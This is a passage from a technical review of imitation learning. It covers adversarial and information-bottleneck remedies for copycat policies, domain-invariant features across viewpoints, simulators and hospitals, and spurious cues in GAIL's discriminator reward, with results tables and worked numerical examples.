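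In *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023), Seo, Hwang and colleagues prove that the action a policy chooses cannot contain more surplus information about the expert's previous action than the policy's features do. Removing all the surplus from the features therefore removes it from the action too. They add that this doesn't make the action a good one, because a policy that always outputs the same command also has no surplus.

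Wen and colleagues argue that their adversary never forces the encoder to discard information about the current action. This is true of features that equal the current action, but the encoder has to infer that action from observations and often cannot be certain. If glare hides the traffic light, knowing the driver's previous action helps predict the current one in the recordings. The adversary penalises the encoder for using the previous action, which raises the imitation loss. This increase is intended, because guessing from the previous action would mislead the policy in a rollout.

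The target-conditioned adversary can also penalise legitimate information. Suppose a feature records that the light has just turned green. If the driver is now pressing the throttle, this feature reveals that the driver was braking a step earlier, so the adversary penalises it. A feature that records only that the light is green is enough for driving off and reveals much less about the previous action.

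Latent actions, which are learned codes that stand for an agent's actions, raise a related concern. *CLAW* (2026) trains an adversary to predict the future observation from the code alone, to keep scene details out of the code. But if a robot's commands are absolute joint positions, the command determines much of the next image, and the adversarial penalty could remove the action from the code too. The paper's experiments did not show this problem, but they did not include agents that control the whole scene.

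### The objective

The full method combines the adversary with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information of any kind passes through the features. The encoder E and action head F minimise the following quantity, and the adversary D maximises it:

V = 𝔼[L(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁).

L is the mean squared error in all the experiments. The first term is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss and the only term that depends on the head.

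The second term is the bottleneck. Instead of a fixed vector, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature, and the head receives a random sample e = μ + σn, where n comes from a standard normal distribution. Writing the sample this way lets the gradient pass through μ and σ despite the randomness. The penalty measures how far the feature's distribution is from the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). For one feature, it is

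KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation, the penalty is zero and the feature is pure noise. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the head can read the feature precisely, and the penalty is 3.8. Averaged over the data, the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between the observations and the features, so a small penalty guarantees that little information gets through. The bottleneck penalizes information about the previous action and about the angle of a knee equally. Training keeps a feature if it lowers the imitation loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

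Wen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for every robot. The feature with a penalty of 3.8 would therefore add 0.0038 to V. That is small compared with the ordinary clone's test error of 0.547 on Humanoid, but close to its test error of 0.0049 on Hopper.

The third term is the adversary's error in predicting the previous action, with a minus sign, as in domain-adversarial training. The adversary receives the mean μ instead of the noisy sample, so the bottleneck's noise does not obscure the cue.

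With squared error, the adversary's lowest possible loss is the variance that remains in the previous action given the adversary's input. This variance is used as a proxy for the conditional entropy. Seo and colleagues point out that this implicitly assumes a Gaussian distribution, which can make the entropy estimate inaccurate.

The weight α, which Wen and colleagues set to 2, decides whether copying still pays. Take the driver who repeats an action 90 per cent of the time, code braking as 0 and throttle as 1, and leave out the bottleneck. From the current action alone, the adversary's best error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. There are three simple policies to compare:

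- If the features equal the previous action, the head's best error is 0.09 and the adversary's error is 0, so V = 0.09.
- If the features are empty, the head can only output 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The adversary's error is 0.09, so V = 0.25 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.07.
- If the features equal the current action, the head makes no error and the adversary's error is still 0.09, so V = −0.18.

At α = 2, copying is the worst of the three, slightly worse than empty features. At α = 1, the values are 0.09, 0.16 and −0.09. Copying is then better than empty features, so a network that has not yet learned to read the traffic light would still gain by copying.

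### Training the three networks

The encoder has four layers, and the head and the adversary have two each. Training runs for 300,000 iterations, each with these steps:

1. Draw 64 short histories, with their actions, from the expert's recordings.
2. Update the encoder and the head to lower V, leaving the adversary unchanged.
3. Add random noise to the features.
4. Update the adversary to raise V, using the noisy features and the expert's current actions.

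The encoder's update has the same direction as it would with gradient reversal. Updating the networks separately let Wen and colleagues give them different learning rates, which they found helpful. The encoder and head start at 0.0002 for all six robots. The adversary starts at the same rate for Walker2d, 0.0005 for Ant and 0.0004 for the other four. All rates fall by a factor of ten three times during training.

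The noise in step 3 makes training more stable. Its standard deviation is 2.0 for Ant, Reacher and HalfCheetah, 1.5 for Humanoid, and 0 for Hopper and Walker2d. GAN researchers had already used such noise to prevent a discriminator from relying on tiny differences between samples. But the noise also weakens the adversary. In principle, an encoder could store the previous action in feature differences that are too small for the adversary to detect through the noise but that the head can still use.

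The paper's appendix describes training in two stages, although the formula for V appears to apply all three terms at once. The encoder first trains with the imitation loss and the target-conditioned adversary. A second network then starts from this encoder, adds the bottleneck, and trains on the imitation loss and the KL penalty, without the adversary's term.

The training uses only recordings, with no rollouts or further help from the expert. The recordings contain 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant, 20,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, and 200,000 for Humanoid. Choosing α from recordings alone is harder. Seo and colleagues later tested several methods of this kind and found all of them sensitive to the weight of the penalty. They chose the weight using the reward each policy earned in rollouts, and describe choosing it without rollouts as an open problem.

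### Rewards on the six robots

Wen and colleagues trained five policies per method and robot and averaged their rewards. They compared their method with four others.

One method is dropout, which hides past observations at random during training so that the policy learns to act without them. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on driving, describes its original use by Bansal and colleagues, who hid a car's past positions in half of the training examples.

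De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine proposed another method in their 2019 paper on causal confusion. It separates the observations into distinct factors, trains a policy that can work with any subset of those factors, and uses trial runs to find the subset that works. Wen and colleagues limited it to 100 interactions with the simulator.

The last two are versions of DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. The trained policy acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the policy reached, and these answers are added to the training data. Each answer counts as one query. In some of the new data, the policy's previous action was wrong and the expert's answer differs from it, so copying the previous action raises the loss there.

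| | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 1,300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | 1,750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| Dropout | 830 | 223 | 577 | −80 | 283 | 406 |
| 2019 causal-confusion method | – | 145 | – | −68 | 474 | 714 |
| Adversary and bottleneck | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
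| DAgger, 100 queries | 2,090 | 978 | 688 | −52 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,240 | 1,120 | 812 | −15 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The adversarial method achieved higher reward than ordinary cloning on every robot. Its reward was 3.7 times as high on Hopper and 2.2 times as high on Walker2d, where the new policy walked with both legs instead of moving only one. Results varied considerably between training runs on these two robots, with standard deviations of 262 and 288.

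Dropout did worse than ordinary cloning on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues explain that dropout was originally tested on a cue in a single input, whereas here the cue is spread over the whole past observation. A recurrent network, which processes observations in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier ones, did not solve the problem either. It matched the ordinary clone on HalfCheetah, scoring 830, but scored −311 on Ant and 190 on Walker2d.

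The 2019 method could not handle the large observations of Ant and Humanoid, and it did worse than ordinary cloning on the other four robots. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the observations into useful factors. In the original experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observation as an explicit input, which makes the cue much easier to isolate.

The adversarial method, which uses no queries, beat DAgger with 100 queries on four robots. With 1,000 queries, DAgger had the higher average on all six. The difference was small on Hopper and HalfCheetah but large on Walker2d, where DAgger reached 2,170 against 1,296. If DAgger started from the same 20,000 recorded steps, the 1,000 queries added 5 per cent more data of the right kind, which helped more than removing information from the features. For Humanoid, Wen and colleagues had to raise the two query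 counts to 100,000 and 500,000.

The adversarial method closed 83 per cent of the gap between ordinary cloning and the expert on HalfCheetah, 67 per cent on Ant, 53 per cent on Hopper and 38 per cent on Walker2d, but only 19 per cent on Reacher and 2 per cent on Humanoid. DAgger also scored far below the expert on Humanoid, so copying the previous action is probably not the main reason the clone fails there.

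### The contribution of each part

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with one part missing:

| | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 2,030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1,260 |
| Bottleneck and unconditioned adversary | 1,629 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1,310 | 795 |
| Target-conditioned adversary only | 1,970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1,260 |
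| Bottleneck and target-conditioned adversary | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |

These results support giving the adversary the current action. The version with the unconditioned adversary was the worst of the four on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and on Ant and HalfCheetah its average was below ordinary cloning's. The information argument predicts this when an adversary removes too much. On Reacher and Walker2d, however, this version did as well as the full method.

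Wen and colleagues conclude that the target-conditioned adversary is the most important component, but the evidence for this is weaker. On its own, the adversary did clearly better than the bottleneck on Hopper and Reacher and somewhat better on Humanoid. The two tied on HalfCheetah, and the bottleneck was slightly ahead on Ant and Walker2d. The bottleneck alone produced the whole improvement on HalfCheetah and 70 per cent of it on Ant, although it doesn't refer to the previous action, so much of the benefit on these robots seems to come from limiting the features in general. Combining the two gave far higher rewards than either part alone on Hopper and about a third more on Walker2d, although rewards on Walker2d varied widely between training runs.

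### Prediction error, leakage and repetition

Wen and colleagues found that the adversarial policies predicted the expert's actions less accurately than the ordinary clones did, with higher loss on held-out recordings for all six robots. The loss rose by about 4 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah, 68 per cent on Walker2d and 78 per cent on Hopper, while the reward rose on every one of them. As in the traffic-light example, the policies with lower held-out loss performed worse.

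A separate measurement on Hopper compares the two kinds of adversary without the bottleneck. The error in predicting the expert's current action was 0.89 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary clone, 9.48 × 10⁻³ with the target-conditioned adversary and 14.62 × 10⁻³ with the unconditioned one. The target-conditioned adversary thus preserved more of the information needed for the current action. (The ordinary clone's error here is about a fifth of the 0.0049 in the comparison across robots, and the paper does not explain the difference, so only comparisons within one set of figures are safe.)

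To test for leakage, Wen and colleagues trained a new network on Hopper after the policy had finished training. This network predicted the previous action from the features and the current action, the same inputs that the adversary receives. Its squared error, times 10⁻³, was:

| Inputs of the new network | Error |
|---|---|
| Current action only | 5.00 ± 0.33 |
| Ordinary clone's features and current action | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
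| Features trained against the adversary, and current action | 5.97 ± 1.32 |

The ordinary clone's features reduced the error by a factor of 13, so they contained much surplus information about the previous action. The adversarially trained features did not reduce the error, which rose from 5.00 to 5.97, a change within the variation between runs. This rise must reflect imperfect training or chance, because an ideal predictor could ignore an additional input and so would never do worse with one.

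This check is stronger than the training adversary's own error because the features stayed fixed while the new network trained. But it covers only one robot, Hopper, and a version of the method without the bottleneck. Hopper is one of the two robots trained without noise on the adversary's input, so the check cannot show whether the noise let information get past the adversary on the other four.

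Wen and colleagues then measured repetition again with the new policies. The next action became harder to predict from earlier ones on all six robots. On Ant, for example, the prediction error rose from 0.0066 to 0.0220, still well below the expert's 0.0691. On Reacher and Walker2d, the error rose above the expert's. The Walker2d error went from 0.0046 to 0.0307, compared with 0.0247 for the expert, so the policy repeated itself less than the expert did, yet it earned only about half the expert's reward. Less repetition is evidence against copying, but beyond some point it no longer brings a policy closer to the expert.

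### Images and later replications

All these results come from joint positions, and each robot has at most a few dozen of them. Wen and colleagues state in their conclusion that the improvement in experiments with images was not yet significant, and they call causal confusion in image-based control an open problem. In their 2021 paper, they write that the earlier solutions had failed to scale to realistic visual tasks.

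Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) later reported results that support this judgement in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. Two of the four researchers, Wen and Yang Gao, had also worked on the original method. The team trained driving policies on 100 hours of recordings from CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with the current camera image and six earlier ones as input. They counted how many test routes each policy completed without a collision and within the time limit. The adversarial policy averaged fewer completed routes than ordinary cloning in five of the six test conditions. In the training town, it averaged 58.0 routes in regular traffic and 31.2 in dense traffic, compared with 67.1 and 34.1 for ordinary cloning. It did better only in dense traffic in new weather, where it averaged 8.7 routes and ordinary cloning averaged 6.0,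 with wide variation between runs.

The adversarial method also did worse than ordinary cloning when Chuang and colleagues trained MuJoCo policies on images. Its average reward was 534 on Walker2d and 270 on HalfCheetah, compared with 614 and 615 for ordinary cloning. They attribute this to the difficulty of adversarial training with large, complex inputs. They were presenting a competing design for image histories, but two of them had helped develop the adversarial method, so a careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the result.

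A group without any of the original researchers repeated the comparison on joint positions in 2023. Seo and colleagues used a public set of expert recordings, took 30,000 steps per robot, and trained policies with windows of two and four observations. Their scores run from 0 to 100:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 2 observations | 32.5 | 53.0 | 74.1 | 56.3 |
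| Adversarial method, 2 observations | 31.9 | 63.1 | 78.2 | 51.1 |
| Cloning, 4 observations | 47.7 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial method, 4 observations | 36.9 | 81.9 | 69.9 | 57.7 |

Only Walker2d shows a clear gain. The differences on HalfCheetah could be due to chance, Ant became somewhat worse, and Hopper became clearly worse with four observations. The 2020 paper had reported its largest relative improvement on Hopper and had found no leakage there. In a CARLA lane-following task, where a fixed, pretrained network first converted the images into features, the adversarial method scored 57.1 and ordinary cloning 52.5, but the results again varied too much to separate the two methods.

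Seo and colleagues' experiments differed from the 2020 ones in several ways. They used 30 times as much data for HalfCheetah and Ant. Their adversary had a third of the policy's learning rate but made five updates for each policy update. They also used a different imitation loss, so the two papers' penalty weights are not comparable. They tuned the weight for each task, which should have given the adversarial method a fair chance, but they were comparing it with their own alternative, a kernel penalty that needs no adversary. Adversarial training is sensitive to such settings, and the 2020 gains may depend on the particular learning rates, noise and amounts of data used.

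## Removing cues that identify the domain

Designers often combine recordings from several domains, such as two cameras, several human demonstrators, or a simulator and a real robot. The domain can then become a spurious cue. Suppose the cup is mostly on the left of the table in a robot's simulated demonstrations and mostly on the right in its real ones. If the simulated and real tables differ in colour, a policy can do well on the recordings by using the colour to choose which way to reach, without finding the cup. It fails when someone puts a cup on the left of the real table.

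The designer knows which camera or machine produced each recording, so this cue is already labeled. The adversary is a domain classifier, as in domain-adversarial training. This training can only remove information that differs between domains. If the expert's previous action predicts the next one equally well in every domain, a policy can copy that action even when the policy's features contain no information about the domain.

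### Third-person imitation

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) studies an agent that sees demonstrations from a viewpoint different from its own. The agent receives images without the expert's actions, and it isn't told which of its own views correspond to which of the expert's. Behavioural cloning needs those actions, so the paper builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, where the agent's reward comes from a discriminator.

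This reward stops being useful when the expert's images all come from one viewpoint and the agent's all come from another, because the discriminator can tell them apart by the background alone. The agent then receives a low reward whatever it does.

Stadie and colleagues divide the discriminator into three networks. An encoder E turns an image oₜ into features eₜ. A class head C receives the features of two images, four steps apart, and predicts whether an expert produced them. A domain classifier D receives the features of one image and predicts its domain. Ideally, C would be as accurate as possible while the mutual information between the features and the domain stayed at zero. In practice, training minimises

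L = CE(C(eₜ, eₜ₊₄), c) + λ CE(D(eₜ), d),

with gradient reversal between the encoder and D. Here c is the class (expert or non-expert), d is the domain, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual log loss of a classifier. The class head receives two images because one is often ambiguous. If a moving point is far from its target, a single image cannot show whether the agent is doing badly or has only just started.

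Stadie and colleagues also need to record a non-expert in the expert's domain, so that the class head has to separate good from bad behaviour within one viewpoint. If that domain contained only successes, class and domain would be the same variable, and features without domain information could not help to recognise an expert.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw successes and failures from the expert's domain, and collect rollouts from the agent in its own domain.
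2. Update the three networks to lower L, with the gradient reversed for the encoder's domain term.
3. Collect new rollouts and reward the agent with the class head's probability that an expert produced the images.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adversary thus acts on the discriminator's features and affects the policy only through the reward.

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks using 50-by-50-pixel images. In the first, a point moves to a target. The two cameras differ by about 40 degrees, and the target changes colour. In the second, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and the lengths of the arm's segments change as well. The third task is to balance an inverted pendulum, and only the pendulum's colour changes.

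The agent learned a reasonable policy on all three tasks, although its reward was unstable early in training. The domain classifier was essential for good performance on each task, while the second image helped only slightly. Agents given demonstrations from their own viewpoint did better than the third-person agents, but the third-person agents were competitive. A policy trained from one viewpoint and then moved to the other failed badly. These results come from learning curves averaged over five runs.

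The weight λ had to be moderate, because a small value left domain information in the features and slowed learning, while a large one destroyed information that the class head needed. On the point task, the final reward fell roughly in proportion to the difference in camera angle. On the pendulum, changing the camera angle made the method fail altogether. Stadie and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a target in the image, which left too little information in features that had to be independent of the camera.

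### Invariant causal imitation learning

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) trains a policy using only recorded demonstrations from at least two domains, which it calls environments. The aim is for the policy to work in another domain from which there is no data. The motivating example is medicine, where a policy trained on doctors' decisions in some hospitals should also work in others, and trying out an unfinished policy on patients would be dangerous.

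One approach assumes that every observation combines a state s and noise η. The state contains everything the expert's action depends on. The noise contains everything else, including the spurious cues, and behaves differently in each environment. One encoder, shared by all environments, extracts s, which is the policy's only input. A separate encoder for each environment extracts η.

An environment classifier learns to predict the environment from s. The shared encoder learns to maximise the entropy of the classifier's output, so its loss is

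L_inv = −H(classifier's output given s).

Maximizing the classifier's entropy differs slightly from gradient reversal, which raises the classifier's loss. Suppose there are two environments and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for changing this to 0.1, because the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. But the features would be just as informative, since a new classifier could swap the two answers. The entropy is 0.33 at both 0.9 and 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5, so maximizing it rewards the encoder only for making the classifier less certain.

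Bica and colleagues add four other terms to the loss. One is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss. Another is the error in predicting the next observation from s, η and the action, which encourages s and η together to retain information about how the environment behaves. A third is a further network's estimate of the mutual information between s and η, and lowering it keeps the two separate.

The fourth term addresses distribution shift. Before training the policy, Bica and colleagues train a model that assigns low "energy" to observations like the expert's and high energy to others. The learned dynamics then predict which observation would follow the policy's chosen action, and the policy's loss includes the energy of that predicted observation. This discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar situations, without requiring rollouts. The published algorithm sums the terms without separate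 weights, and the energy term updates only the policy head.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The state s must have the same distribution in every environment, and the expert must respond to it in the same way. Only the noise may differ between environments, and it must differ between the training environments. The observations must include every variable that influences the expert.

In three of their control tasks, Bica and colleagues added three spurious inputs, which were copies of existing state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test environments, the multiplier was a random number between −1 and 1. In a fourth task, the video game BeamRider, they rotated the screen 10 degrees left or right for training and left it upright for testing. With 1 to 20 demonstrations per environment, their method consistently earned more reward in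 the test environments than ordinary cloning and seven other methods. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, removing the environment classifier's term hurt performance more than removing any other addition to the cloning loss.

They also used intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added 20 variables that equalled the doctor's decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.8 in the test environment. Their policy agreed with the doctors in 85.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 78.3 per cent for ordinary cloning and 79.4 per cent for the next best method.

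The size of this improvement is hard to interpret. If the added variables are binary like the decision, each one is the opposite of the decision in 80 to 90 per cent of training cases but only 20 per cent of test cases. A policy that relied on them entirely would be wrong for most test patients, so the ordinary clone probably relied on them only partly. Agreement with doctors also does not measure how patients would fare if the policy made the decisions.

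Later results are less favourable to domain classifiers. In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024) compared gradient reversal and the entropy loss with their own method, which needs no domain labels. It alters the noise part of an observation and penalises any resulting change in the state features. They trained agents in five domains and tested them in five others, on three simulated robots and BeamRider. Their method generalised best, even though both adversarial methods used domain labels. All the versions used a discriminator for the reward, so the comparison did not directly test Bica and colleagues' full method.

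### When experts act differently in each domain

Bica and colleagues assume that the state has the same distribution in every domain and that the expert always responds to it in the same way. Together, these assumptions imply that each action has the same frequency in every domain. They therefore fail if, for example, drivers turn left at 80 per cent of junctions in town A but 20 per cent in town B.

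Suppose a sign at each junction shows the correct turn. A policy that reads the sign makes no errors in either town. Now suppose an adversary has made the features independent of the town. The action head receives only these features, so it turns left with the same frequency q in both towns. In town A, it must disagree with the driver at a share of at least |0.8 − q| of the junctions, and in town B at a share of at least |q − 0.2|. Therefore

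err_A + err_B ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

With q = 0.5, the policy is wrong at 30 per cent or more of the junctions in each town. With q = 0.8, it can be perfect in town A but is wrong at 60 per cent or more of the junctions in town B. The encoder cannot simply pass on what the sign shows, because the sign contains information about the town. A domain classifier that predicted "A" at every left turn and "B" at every right turn would be correct 80 per cent of the time.

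The limit is weaker when the feature distributions of the two towns are only partly aligned. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The policy's left-turn frequencies in the two towns can then differ by up to δ, so its errors sum to at least 0.6 − δ. A perfect policy therefore needs feature distributions that differ considerably between the towns, with δ at least 0.6.

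Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related bound for two-class problems. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence measured in bits. In the notation of the example,

err_A + err_B ≥ ½ (d_JS(actions) − d_JS(features))²,

provided that the actions differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. The proof compares four distributions of actions: the expert's and the policy's in each domain. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the expert's actions in A and in B is at most the sum of three distances: from expert to policy in A, from the policy in A to the policy in B, and from policy to expert in B. The middle distance is at most the distance between the features, because the head cannot make two distributions easier to tell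 apart. Each of the other two is at most the square root of the error in that domain. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

The divergence between the expert's actions in the two towns is 0.278 bits. If the features are fully aligned, the bound is about 0.14, much weaker than the 0.6 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not always the tightest. For instance, it is zero when both classes are equally common in both domains, even if the encoder has matched each class with its opposite, as in the earlier example of cars and lorries.

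Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal on pairs of datasets of handwritten and photographed digits that differ in how common some digits are. Accuracy on the target rose during the first ten or so iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory, though the experiment does not rule out other causes of the decline.

In their setting, the target domain has no labels, so the designer does not notice the growing error there. The problem is easier to detect in imitation learning when the designer has demonstrations with actions from both domains, because the behavioural cloning loss rises as the adversary removes information that the policy needs. The designer can then reduce λ.

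The same calculation applies to third-person imitation. Suppose half the rollouts from the expert's domain succeed, and all the agent's rollouts are labelled non-expert. If the features are independent of the domain, the class head's error rates in the two domains sum to at least 0.5. While the agent is still poor, features that show poor behaviour also help identify the agent's domain, so adversarial training penalises them. This might contribute to the instability that Stadie and colleagues saw early in training. The conflict eases as the agent improves, because successes then occur in both domains.

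The standard response is to align features conditionally on the action. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) argues that aligning overall feature distributions is fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ between domains, and proposes matching the distributions conditionally on the label instead. For a cloned policy, the domain classifier can receive the expert's current action as a second input, as in Wen and colleagues' target-conditioned adversary. Training then penalizes features that record town A's road markings as well as the correct turn, but not features that show only the turn.

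This remedy requires the expert's actions in both domains, which videos from another viewpoint lack.

### Simulators and real robots

Robot researchers now often train one policy on a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones, which is called co-training. The two sources usually contain different situations in different proportions, so the two-towns problem arises here too.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, align features with optimal transport, which needs no adversary. For each batch of simulated and real frames, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to pair them. The cost of pairing simulated frame i with real frame j is

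C_ij = α₁ × (distance between features) + α₂ × (distance between robot poses).

The encoder then learns to lower the total cost, which brings the features of paired frames closer together. Because the cost includes the pose, a simulated frame with the gripper above the cup tends to pair with a real frame that shows the same position. In principle, Cheng and colleagues would use actions here, but the simulated and real controllers represent actions differently, so they use the pose instead. Their "unbalanced" version also allows frames to remain unpaired, with a penalty. If 80 per cent of simulated frames and 20 per cent of real ones show a left turn, the surplus frames can stay unpaired.

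They used 10 to 25 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task, and tested the robot with starting positions or textures that only the simulated data contained. With camera images, their method's average success rate over three tasks was 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for plain co-training and zero for policies trained on only one source. With three-dimensional point clouds, it was 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for co-training.

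In simulated tests with images, Cheng and colleagues also tested a method that matches the average features of the two domains without regard to pose or action. It succeeded 50 per cent of the time in the target domain, compared with 71 per cent for plain co-training and 78 per cent for optimal transport. This supports conditional alignment, although the two alignment methods also differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues did not test an adversary.

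Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a real robot in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*. They had 50 real demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones for each of three tasks: fitting a nut, putting a mug away and hanging a mug up. They tried three ratios of real to simulated data and ran 30 trials with each. The table gives successes out of 30. The task columns use the best ratio for each task, and the last column averages all nine combinations of task and ratio.

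| Method | Nut | Mug away | Mug hung | Average at best ratio | Average over all ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8.3 | – |
| Plain co-training | 17 | 16 | 13 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Optimal transport | 17 | 15 | 11 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Domain adversary | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Domain label | 15 | 17 | 14 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Adversary and domain label | 23 | 22 | 18 | 21.0 | 16.3 |

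The adversary and optimal transport tied, and neither improved on plain co-training. Differences of about one success in 30 are well within chance. The combination that Lei and colleagues propose did clearly best, with a 70 per cent success rate at the best ratios, compared with 51 per cent for plain co-training. Choosing the best of three ratios raises every method's score, but the combination also has the highest average across all three.

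The combination gives the action head a label marking the input as simulated or real, while the adversary removes domain information from the other features. At run time, the policy averages its predictions with the "real" label and with no label. Using only the prediction with the label gave an average of 18.7 at the best ratios. The 0.6 limit no longer applies, because the head receives the domain directly and can choose actions in different proportions in each domain.

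Lei and colleagues explain the result with two requirements. Features from simulation and reality must be similar enough for the policy to use simulated experience on the real robot. They must also differ enough for the policy to choose the right action when the correct actions differ, for instance because the real mug is heavier.

Their experiments with pairs of simulators support both parts. When they trained the encoder to make the domains easier to tell apart, average success fell from 52 to 47 per cent. In most settings, success was higher when the two domains' features were closer, though the correlation could turn negative when the simulators looked alike but differed in physics. Plain co-training alone seems to partly meet both requirements. Its simulated and real features overlapped in two-dimensional plots, but a small network could still identify the domain from them with nearly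 100 per cent accuracy.

The two studies' results for optimal transport do not necessarily conflict. Cheng and colleagues select similar simulated and real trajectories for each batch, a step they consider important but Lei and colleagues left out. Cheng and colleagues also saw their largest gains in situations absent from the real demonstrations, where a policy depends most on what it learned in simulation.

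## Spurious cues in the discriminator that supplies the reward

In third-person imitation, a discriminator supplies the agent's reward, and a difference in camera angle alone can make that reward useless. Even when the expert and the agent share a camera and a robot, they can still differ in irrelevant ways, such as the lighting or the position of an object unrelated to the task. If the discriminator relies on such a cue, the reward hardly depends on what the agent does.

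### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method for training an agent that can practise in its environment but receives no reward from it and cannot question the expert. An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Many versions are slow because they repeat the whole of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon prove that the two steps together amount to matching a distribution, and GAIL matches it directly.

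The distribution is the occupancy measure, which gives how often a policy π meets each situation s and takes action a there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure behaves like the expert. Exact matching is impractical, because a finite set of recordings omits most situations and the agent would have to avoid all of them. GAIL therefore measures closeness with a discriminator, as a GAN does for images. With the discriminator term as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) states it, the objective is

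min over π, max over D: 𝔼_expert[log D(s, a)] + 𝔼_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the expert produced the pair, and the entropy H(π) rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes the result as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures minus the entropy term.

In a GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes directly to the generator. But an agent's next observation depends on the physics of its environment, and gradients usually can't pass back through that. GAIL therefore turns the discriminator's output into a reward, commonly R = −log(1 − D), and trains the policy by reinforcement learning.

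This reward can correct the cloned car that never drives off. In the 100-step recording, the driver brakes for 60 steps at red and presses the throttle for 40 steps at green, while the clone brakes throughout. Leaving out the discount, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for braking at red, which driver and clone do equally often, and 0 for braking at green, which only the clone does. The rewards are 0.69 and 0 respectively. If the clone happens to press the throttle at one green step, the discriminator outputs 0.4/(0.4 + 0.01) = 0.98 there and the reward is 3.7. Reinforcement learning then makes that action more frequent. Behavioural cloning lacks this correction, but GAIL needs many rollouts to make it.

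### Why spurious cues gain weight as the agent improves

The correction works only if the discriminator uses behaviour to distinguish the agent from the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this becomes less likely as training succeeds. An unskilled agent differs from the expert in both behaviour and irrelevant details, and the discriminator can use either to tell them apart. As the agent improves, its behaviour gets closer to the expert's but the irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator has to rely more on those.

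Suppose a robot has to lift a block. The expert holds the block up in 80 per cent of its frames. Because of the lamps in the room, 90 per cent of the expert's frames are bright and 90 per cent of the agent's are dark, whatever the agent does. If p and q are the frequencies of a frame in the expert's and the agent's data, the best discriminator satisfies D/(1 − D) = p/q, so the reward is log(1 + p/q). Early in training, the agent lifts the block in 10 per cent of its frames. A dark frame with the block lifted then has p/q = (0.8/0.1) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.89 and earns 0.64. A dark frame without the lift earns 0.02. The same calculation gives the following differences in reward:

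| | Agent lifts in 10% of frames | Agent lifts in 70% of frames |
|---|---|---|
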